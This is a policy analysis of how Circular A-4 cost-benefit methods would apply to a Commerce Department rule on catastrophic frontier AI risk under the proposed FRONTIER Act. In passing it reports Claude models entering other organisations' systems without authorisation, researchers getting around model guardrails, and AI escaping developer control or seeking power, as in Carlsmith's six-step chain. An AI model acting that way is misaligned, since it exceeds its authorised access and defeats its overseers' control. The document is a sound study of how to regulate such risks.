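# Whether Circular A-4 Methods Could Support a Federal Rule on Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI

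## How a federal frontier AI rule would be analysed and reviewed

Before a US federal agency can issue a large regulation, it has to estimate the regulation's costs and benefits and compare it with other ways of achieving the same goal. The agency presents these estimates in a regulatory impact analysis. It follows the methods in Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees the federal budget and federal regulation. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the rule and the analysis together before the agency may publish them.

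Agencies have mostly used these methods on hazards with a long record, such as car crashes, air pollution and workplace injuries. An analyst can count past deaths, estimate how many a rule would prevent, and compare the dollar value of those lives with the rule's cost. Frontier AI models, the most capable ones, may pose a hazard with no such record. A model might help somebody build a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack on its own, or escape its developer's control. Some researchers think the worst outcomes include human extinction, and agencies have little practice in valuing losses on that scale.

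A few requirements determine whether the methods of Circular A-4 could support a federal rule against such a catastrophe, and they are easier to test on a specific rule. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026 that Congress has not enacted, would order the Commerce Department to write such a rule.

### From statute to courtroom

An agency can regulate only where Congress has given it the power, so a rule starts with a statute. Agency staff then draft the rule, a preamble that explains it and, if the rule is large enough, the regulatory impact analysis. The next steps follow Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and every president since has kept in some form.

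Under President Clinton's order, an agency should adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs. President Reagan's 1981 order was stricter and required benefits to outweigh costs. Clinton's order also allows for effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". An agency can therefore defend a rule whose priced benefits fall short of its costs, as long as it can explain why the unpriced benefits make up the difference. A rule against AI catastrophe would depend heavily on that allowance.

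OIRA reviews only "significant" rules, and only some of those need the full analysis. A rule is economically significant if it has an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or if it would materially harm the economy, a sector of it, competition, jobs, public health or a few other listed interests. Benefits as well as costs can count toward the $100 million. A smaller rule may still go to OIRA, for instance because it raises novel legal or policy issues, but it needs only a lighter assessment. *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003), the then OMB director's memorandum sending the Circular to agency heads, tied the Circular to section 6(a)(3)(C) of the order, which covers economically significant rules.

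Texts from 2023 and 2024 often give the threshold as $200 million because President Biden raised it to that level in April 2023 through Executive Order 14094. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the earlier threshold of $100 million applies again. PolicyRisk's *OMB Circular A-4*, a guide last updated in May 2026, gives the $100 million figure.

OIRA has up to 90 days to review a draft rule, and this period can be extended. Its staff send the draft to other agencies and White House offices, meet outside groups that ask to be heard, and press the agency for changes. OIRA can then clear the rule or return it with a letter explaining why. The regulatory analysis alone can be grounds for returning a rule. In a memorandum about the 2003 guidelines, OMB told agencies that its analysts were checking for compliance with Circular A-4 and that it could return a rule over its analysis.

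Once OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it as a proposed rule in the Federal Register and invites public comment. Executive Order 12866 recommends a comment period of at least 60 days in most cases. The agency must respond to the significant comments, correct any faults commenters found in the rule or the analysis, and send both to OIRA again before publishing the final rule. A major rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, which gives Congress time to consider overturning it.

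Companies or advocacy groups that object to the rule can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies act, by arguing that the rule is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. They cannot sue for a breach of Executive Order 12866, because the order creates no rights that a court will enforce. But the regulatory impact analysis is part of the record before the court, so a poorly supported estimate in it can still weaken the agency's case.

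### What Circular A-4 requires

The 2003 Circular runs to about fifty pages and covers rules of every kind. An agency that follows it has to supply:

- A statement of need. The agency identifies the problem, often a market failure such as harm to people outside the transaction, and explains why federal regulation would deal with it better than the states, the courts or the market. If a statute orders the rule, the agency describes the statute and how much discretion it leaves.
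- A baseline, meaning the best assessment of how the world would look without the rule. Analysts measure every benefit and every cost as a difference from the baseline.
- Alternatives. Where a standard could be tighter or looser, the agency should generally analyse at least three options: its preferred one, a stricter one and a milder one. The White House's *Circular A-4, Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agency staff, adds that agencies should consider flexible tools such as warnings, default rules and disclosure requirements, and should set performance objectives where feasible instead of prescribing how firms must behave.
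- Benefits and costs for each alternative, in numbers and then in dollars as far as the evidence allows. Analysts convert future amounts to present values at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent a year. For health and safety rules they also report cost-effectiveness, the cost of each unit of health gained.
- A treatment of uncertainty that grows with the stakes. For a small rule, a frank description and some sensitivity tests may do. For a rule with annual effects of $1 billion or more, the agency must present a formal quantitative analysis, with probability distributions for the outcomes that matter.
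- A discussion of the effects it could not price. The agency describes them, counts them in physical units if it can, and explains why it could not go further. It may also work out how large an unpriced benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost, a calculation known as break-even analysis.

The agency then puts the totals into a standard accounting statement, which Bolten linked to a separate law, the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act.

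The uncertainty requirement looks like the hardest of these for a rule on AI catastrophe to meet. The Circular requires a formal probability analysis for rules above the $1 billion line, which OMB listed among the significant changes from its earlier guidance. A shortage of data does not automatically excuse an agency, because analysts may build the distributions from simulation models or expert judgement. The Circular mentions the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. It also lets an agency present separate scenarios without probabilities when scientific uncertainty is too large to do more. An AI rule could plausibly fall under either passage. It is unsettled which one OIRA would apply, and much of the analysis would depend on that choice.

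The analysis would also depend on which version of the Circular applies. OMB issued the original in September 2003 to refine a 1996 "best practices" document, and proposed a 91-page revision in April 2023. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the draft with the 2003 text section by section and found new or expanded guidance on the scope of analysis, alternatives, distributional effects, uncertainty and discount rates. OMB finished the revision in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text, which agencies now use. Separately from the analysis, the order requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one.

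The 2003 and 2023 versions of OMB's Circular A-4 share much of their framework, and both describe regulatory analysis as "a formal way of organizing the evidence". The change most likely to mislead readers of older AI policy papers is the discount rate. The 2023 version set it at 2 percent, which makes a dollar of benefit 30 years away worth about 55 cents today. At the reinstated 2003 rates of 3 and 7 percent, that dollar is worth about 41 cents and 13 cents, respectively.

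### The rule the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes it as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act. The bill is numbered H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

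The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning. (The printed bill has lost the superscript and reads "10✖26", which is 260. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the intended figure.) A company's duties increase with its size, measured together with its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

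| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department; report on catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months |
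| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table. A company that breaks the transparency or verification provisions faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

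The bill's definition of catastrophic risk determines what the rule is supposed to prevent. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways. It may provide help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It may, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes a drop in share prices, because "property" does not cover the loss of equity value.

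This definition's single-incident condition leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as a million small frauds, so an agency could not easily count preventing such harm among the rule's main benefits. The definition also covers everything from an accident that seriously injures 51 people to the death of all eight billion, which is over a hundred million times larger. One average figure for "a catastrophe" would be almost useless to OIRA, so the analysis would have to divide the category by size.

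A safety framework, which the bill calls a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The developer must set out the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, how it tests for them, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. The framework must also cover the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a stolen copy), incident response and internal governance.

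The independent verification organisations would judge whether all this is adequate, whereas the yearly audit mainly checks whether the company has followed its framework. The benchmark for adequacy is a kind of cost-benefit test, in which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods. It can lose the licence if advances in technology make those methods obsolete. Developers must give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

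Much of this the statute would impose directly. The Commerce Department's part is to fill in the detail, through a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and by ordinary notice and comment. Within 180 days of enactment the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks;
- the licensing and oversight of verification organisations, including conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for their assessments;
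- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or to a framework is large enough to trigger new duties.

The bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the compute and revenue thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, even if better algorithms let smaller training runs reach dangerous capabilities.

According to Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, independently of these regulations, after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could last 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time. The bill would also bar states from adding their own duties on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The office's summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

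The Commerce regulations would almost certainly be economically significant, at least the framework and licensing rules. A very large developer spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so three companies at that minimum would spend about $10 billion. A rule that raised their costs by one percent would add about $100 million a year, the threshold for economic significance. The expected benefits could also reach that threshold, since cutting the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 million a year. A cut of one full percentage point is worth $1 billion a year, which would require a formal uncertainty analysis. Commerce could hardly claim the benefits that motivate the bill without also having to meet that requirement, the strictest in the Circular.

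The deadline is tighter than it looks because review and public comment alone could take 240 days, if OIRA used its full 90 days on both the proposed and final rules and the comment period lasted 60 days. Drafting the rule and answering comments would take additional time. Under Executive Order 12866, an agency facing a legal deadline must notify OIRA early and follow the normal procedure as far as practicable. In practice, this means a shorter review and a thinner analysis, or a late rule. The office that would manage the process also does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the definitions section establishes the Under Secretary responsible for this work.

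Delay would affect some parts of the scheme more than others. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, working from the list in the statute, whether or not the Commerce regulations were ready. But the duty to obtain independent verification begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation able to do the work, so each month the licensing rule spent at OIRA could delay verification by a month.

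Commerce might end up analysing a rule with different thresholds and deadlines from those in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which is the version formally before the House. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated Act and said that the full bill text would follow, according to her press release as carried by Targeted News Service.

### Federal law as of December 2026

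No binding federal safety rule of this kind exists, and the executive branch's measures so far are voluntary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14409 of June 2 and adds that it explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September is also voluntary.

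Congress has made little progress so far on its many AI proposals. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor. Senators were meanwhile discussing a different design, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Depending on how Congress wrote it, a duty of care might need far less rulemaking than the FRONTIER Act, and therefore far less analysis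 under Circular A-4.

Even under a voluntary system, the government has some hold over developers. Mills also reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. If that account is right, Commerce has already put a binding restriction on particular frontier models. But unlike a general safety rule, a letter to one company under export-control law sets no standard for other developers' frameworks, and it did not have to go through the notice, comment and cost-benefit analysis that the FRONTIER Act regulations would face.

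## What developers would do without the rule

A regulatory impact analysis opens by explaining why the rule is needed and how companies would behave without it. Commerce could begin explaining the need by citing the FRONTIER Act, because the Act would require a rule and the Circular lets an agency point to its statute. But Commerce would still have to examine the reasons to expect developers to take too little care, because those reasons are also the best guide to how developers would behave without the rule.

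### Why developers might take too little care

The Circular lists several market failures that can justify a rule, including harm to people outside a transaction and inadequate information. Frontier AI plausibly involves both. Most of the people who would die in an engineered pandemic are not the developer's customers and have no contract with it that puts a price on the danger.

Courts can make a developer pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected saving is $500 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected saving is only $50 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. A company worth $2 trillion could pay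 for the whole disaster and would therefore have reason to buy the safeguard, but no company could pay for a pandemic that killed tens of millions.

Competition also discourages longer testing. Every developer might prefer that all of them test for three more months, but one that did so alone might lose customers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

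Outsiders also know much less than developers about how dangerous a model is. Customers cannot pay extra for the safer model if they cannot tell which one it is. Companies have volunteered some information about recent failures, but outsiders cannot tell how much they leave out. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases that Anthropic reported of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, along with testing incidents that Meta and OpenAI disclosed.

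Developers already have strong reasons to prevent frequent and visible failures, because business customers will drop a supplier whose model leaks their data. Concern for reputation does little to prevent rare failures. A careless developer with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster still has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years, so customers would struggle to distinguish it from a careful one.

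Insurers could inspect developers and charge careless ones higher premiums, but they have no record of losses on which to base those premiums, and they cap their payouts. Congress faced a similar gap in insurance for nuclear power in 1957. Private insurers would cover about $60 million for a reactor accident, so the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million in federal coverage.

Weil (2024) proposes a way around the asset cap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, courts would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it took. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened. This might work, but courts would have to change their approach to punitive damages, and a baseline has to describe the law as it is likely to be.

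Developers' executives would also die in an extinction event, so their stake in preventing one isn't capped by their company's assets. This is a serious objection to the simplest version of the market-failure argument. But an executive who weighs only a few lives against a large fortune will accept more risk than a public that weighs eight billion. An executive who expects a rival to build the same model anyway also gains little safety by holding back. And the survival motive doesn't apply to a disaster that kills a million people but spares the developer's staff. The argument for a rule looks strongest for disasters of about that size, because most developers couldn't pay for the losses and wouldn't be personally threatened.

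Commerce would also have to explain why the federal government should act when states already have. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters argued for uniform standards in place of a fifty-state patchwork. Lawyers disagree about how much of a patchwork there is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging one, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and the result as a de facto national standard. If the laws are that similar, developers already face roughly one set of duties across the country, so Commerce has less to fix.

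### What the law already requires

The 2003 Circular tells agencies setting a baseline to consider how the market would evolve, what other government rules require, and how far companies comply with those rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) warns its analysts that the baseline's level of detail determines which analyses are possible later. For an AI rule, Commerce would need to set a baseline for each duty separately, because existing law overlaps with only some of them.

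California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's further duties on transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblowers. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

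New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version copies California's threshold for a large developer, $500 million in yearly revenue, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until January 2028.

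The three states differ most on outside audits. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* recounts that California's legislature dropped the audit requirement in earlier proposals. New York's legislature did the same. Illinois kept the requirement and will require an audit every year.

European law covers the same companies. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine their developers from August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed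 only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Developers usually sell the same model in Europe and the United States, so tests done to meet EU requirements also protect Americans. But a developer can release a model late in Europe or not at all, and the baseline should not count EU requirements for a model that is never sold there.

Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports are therefore mostly part of the baseline, and yearly audits will be added in 2028. None of these laws requires a government-licensed organisation to judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. Most of the extra benefit of the Commerce rule would have to come from requiring this judgment, or from setting stricter minimum standards for frameworks than developers would choose.

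### What developers have promised

Several leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. SB 53 has made these frameworks partly binding, since California can penalise a company for breaking its own. But the company still writes its framework and can weaken it if it publishes its reasons.

Two developers have given outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements resemble the verification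 that the FRONTIER Act would require, except that the assessors need no government licence and no law requires the developers to continue the arrangements.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers more companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it. Each agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee all of it. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding.

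Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies set on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A baseline could therefore count an auditor as hired in 2026, but there would be no basis for assuming a completed audit in 2027.

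Companies have some reason to keep these promises. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was just over half of the available marks, and scores for securing model weights were especially low. The scores are based on public disclosures, so some companies may have done more than they disclosed. Still, it is more sensible to start by assuming that companies will keep about half of their promises than that they will keep none or all of them.

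### How the baseline changes the result

As an invented example, suppose that all the measures a Commerce rule might require would together cost developers $300 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.4 percentage points, a benefit worth $400 million a year. Suppose also that every measure is equally cost-effective. State and European law already ensure that developers take 40 percent of these measures. Developers have voluntarily promised another 50 percent, and nobody takes the remaining 10 percent. The rule would also add $40 million a year in federal paperwork costs, regardless of what developers already do.

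| Promises that developers keep without the rule | Share of the measures that the rule adds | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $220 million | $240 million | $20 million |
| Half | 35% | $145 million | $140 million | −$5 million |
| All | 10% | $70 million | $40 million | −$30 million |

The more developers would do without the rule, the smaller its costs and benefits. Paperwork costs stay the same, however, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test if Commerce ignores developers' promises but not if it assumes they will keep all of them. If developers do keep every promise, neither the costs nor the benefits reach $100 million, and the rule might not need a full regulatory impact analysis.

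Whichever baseline Commerce chooses, it has to take both costs and benefits from that row. It would be tempted to claim that the rule costs only $70 million because companies already do most of what it requires, and also that it brings $240 million in benefits because they cannot be trusted to do so. Those figures rest on contradictory assumptions about developers' behaviour. A trade association could make the opposite mistake and set the $220 million cost against the $40 million benefit. The baseline should also fit the argument for the rule. If Commerce blames competition for weak safeguards, it cannot easily assume that companies will keep every promise under competitive pressure.

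A table for a single year also leaves out the chance that developers will later abandon their promises. If each promise has a 15 percent chance of lapsing every year, about 44 percent will still hold after five years. A rule that changed nothing on its first day could still prevent most of that decline. This may be the rule's main effect on the most careful developers.

Averages across companies can also mislead. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the accord. If the developers that make no promises, or break them, also pose the greatest risks, then keeping half the promises would provide much less than half the protection. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act would contain few companies, so Commerce could describe each one separately.

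### Losing the state laws

The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the House of Representatives, would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. "New" could mean obligations that states create after enactment, in which case the bar would not affect the three existing state laws. It could also mean any obligations beyond the federal ones. The sponsors seem to intend the broader meaning, since the summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the three existing laws as targets.

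On that reading, protection could fall before it rose. The preemption section has no start date, so it would presumably apply from enactment, while the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, California's framework duty would lapse that day, and the federal replacement would begin on July 1, 2028. Illinois's audit duty, due to start in January 2028, would never take effect, so developers would owe neither a state nor a federal audit for the first half of that year. Independent verification would begin even later. The commerce secretary's emergency powers and the companies' own promises would make up for some of this, but for a year developers would have fewer routine legal duties than without the bill.

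Some of the loss could be permanent. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would count as large in California but not under the federal bill, so it would no longer have to provide a framework. The bill would also cover some developers that state laws do not, such as one with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending.

State law would probably also have changed without the rule. New York's regulator may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and WilmerHale expects a sharp increase in state and federal legislation after the November midterms. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review the framework regulations every year, so the federal standard could tighten too. But if it tightened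 more slowly than state laws would have, there would be less protection with the rule than without it.

Developers could avoid duplicate paperwork without preemption. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal standard that is substantially similar or stricter, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, and Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York.

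The analysis counts the loss of state law only if it uses a pre-statute baseline. That baseline describes the world without the FRONTIER Act, where the state laws still apply, so their removal counts against the federal scheme. A post-statute baseline assumes the Act has already displaced those laws, so the analysis credits the Commerce rule with filling a gap that the Act created.

The 2003 Circular calls for a pre-statute baseline when a rule mostly restates duties that the statute would impose anyway. Agencies may add a post-statute baseline for the parts they can decide. Hay and Xie found that the 2023 draft recommended the post-statute baseline in certain circumstances, so returning to the 2003 text makes it harder for Commerce to leave preemption out of its analysis.

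Commerce would probably need at least three baselines:

- the world without the Act, with existing laws in force and about half of the voluntary promises kept;
- the same world, but with states continuing to tighten their laws;
- the world with the Act in force but without the Commerce regulations, to isolate the effect of the department's own decisions.

The Circular recommends analysing several baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice would significantly change the results. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours free markets, advises agencies to compare every regulatory alternative with each baseline. With three alternatives and three baselines, Commerce would have to prepare nine sets of estimates within the bill's 180-day deadline. The headline figures should use the baseline that assumes no Act and half the promises kept, because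 it accounts for both the protection the federal scheme would add and the state protection it would remove.

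## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

Commerce would have to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is under the baseline. It would need a probability for each year and each size of event, from the bill's threshold of just over 50 deaths up to extinction. If the rule exceeds the Circular's $1 billion threshold, Commerce would also need a distribution around each probability to show how far off it might be.

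### Why one figure for "AI risk" is not enough

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests). In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The experts gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same date. Either 62 or 2 percent could be reported as the risk from AI, depending on which event is meant.

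The 2 percent matters far more to a cost-benefit analysis than the 62 percent. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, a 62 percent chance is about 4 percent a year, which at 50 deaths per event gives two expected deaths a year. A 2 percent chance over the same period is about 0.08 percent a year, but a tenth of humanity is 800 million people, so the expected toll is about 660,000 deaths a year. The figure of two deaths is a minimum, because many events above the threshold would kill far more than 50 people. Even so, if Commerce knew exactly how often smaller AI disasters would happen, it would still know very little about the rule's benefits.

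Commerce could divide events by size, starting from published forecasts for events that would kill roughly 50, 100,000, one million and 800 million people, and for human extinction. It would have to estimate the probabilities of events between those sizes.

Commerce would also have to adjust for differences between LEAP's definition and the bill's. LEAP's damage threshold is $100 billion, a hundred times the bill's, which on its own would make the panel's estimate too low for the bill's purposes. But LEAP's definition also covers events that the bill's does not. The panel most often expected the damage to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and some of those events would involve no frontier model or would fall under the bill's exclusion for lawful federal activity. It is hard to tell which difference affects the estimate more,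 so Commerce would do better to commission a forecast that uses the bill's own definition.

### Incident records and extrapolation

To estimate the risk of car crashes, an agency would start with accident records. Similar records exist for AI. The OECD runs a monitor that documents AI incidents, and companies have disclosed others, such as the intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic reported. An agency could use these records to estimate a yearly rate for small harms, but they put almost no upper limit on the rate of catastrophes. Even if the probability of a catastrophe were 53 percent a year, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of four years passing without one (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

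Near misses are more informative. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines equipment failures at reactors and estimates how likely each one was to end in core damage, given the safety systems that still worked. It can do this because engineers know which pumps and valves stand between a fault and a meltdown. An analyst could try the same method on a model that got out of its test environment, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI safeguards. The analyst would therefore have to guess the most important number, the probability that the escape would have led to catastrophe. Incident counts also rise when more people use AI or look for failures, even if each use is no more dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour incident reports would improve the record, but too late for Commerce's first analysis.

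Another approach is to estimate the probability of rare large events from common small ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes. They often fit a power law, in which the probability of an event larger than *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α, and extend the curve to sizes nobody has observed. The result depends heavily on α. An event with 800 million deaths is 16 million times as large as one with 50. If the smaller event has a 4 percent chance each year, the larger one has a yearly chance of 1 in 400 million when α is 1, and 1 in 100,000 when α is 0.5.

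The LEAP experts' figures imply an α of about 0.23, at which an event ten times deadlier is only 40 percent less likely. The experts evidently don't think of the largest events as scaled-up versions of small ones. That seems reasonable, since an engineered pandemic would not necessarily stop at a few thousand deaths. It also means that even excellent data on small accidents could not establish the probability of the largest events.

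Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked for broader categories of events with some history, such as encounters between intelligent species or earlier threats that people plausibly claimed could cause extinction. The work also lists reasons to distrust these comparisons, including that biological causes of extinction may differ from AI-related ones. An analyst can change the estimate substantially by choosing a different category, and OIRA would have no obvious way to decide which choice was right.

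### Chains of steps and models of particular attacks

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the risk into six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- By 2070, developers can feasibly build AI systems that plan, act and understand their situation well enough to gain real power (65 percent).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
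- Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
- Some of the flawed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 percent).
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control (40 percent).
- That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplied together, these give about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

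Small changes to the inputs change the product a lot. If every step is ten percentage points more likely (with the last capped at 100 percent), the product rises to 13 percent. If every step is ten points less likely, it falls to 1.6 percent. Few people could defend their estimate of any one step to within ten points. A chain like this also covers only one route to catastrophe, so it leaves out, for example, a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen. It would mainly help Commerce see which step a rule might affect.

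Models of particular attacks have more data behind them. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and comparison with similar events. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The paper equates this increase to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The result depends as much on this death toll as on the probability, and past attacks provide little evidence for the toll.

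*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put a similar question to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts are for 2028, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The two studies put AI's contribution at 0.85 and 1.2 percentage points a year, unusually close agreement for this subject. But both rely on expert judgement about an event with very few examples, so the experts in both could be making the same error.

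*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general procedure for estimating the risk from cyberattacks. Analysts start with attackers who make little or no use of AI. They describe who might attack and which tactics they need, then estimate how often they try, how likely each tactic is to work, and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then judge how these estimates would change if the attackers used an AI model with given test scores, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations of the inputs to produce a distribution for the total risk. Small improvements in individual tactics compound when an attack needs several of them. If an attack needs five tactics and AI raises each one's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, the chance that the whole attack works rises from 3 to 8 percent.

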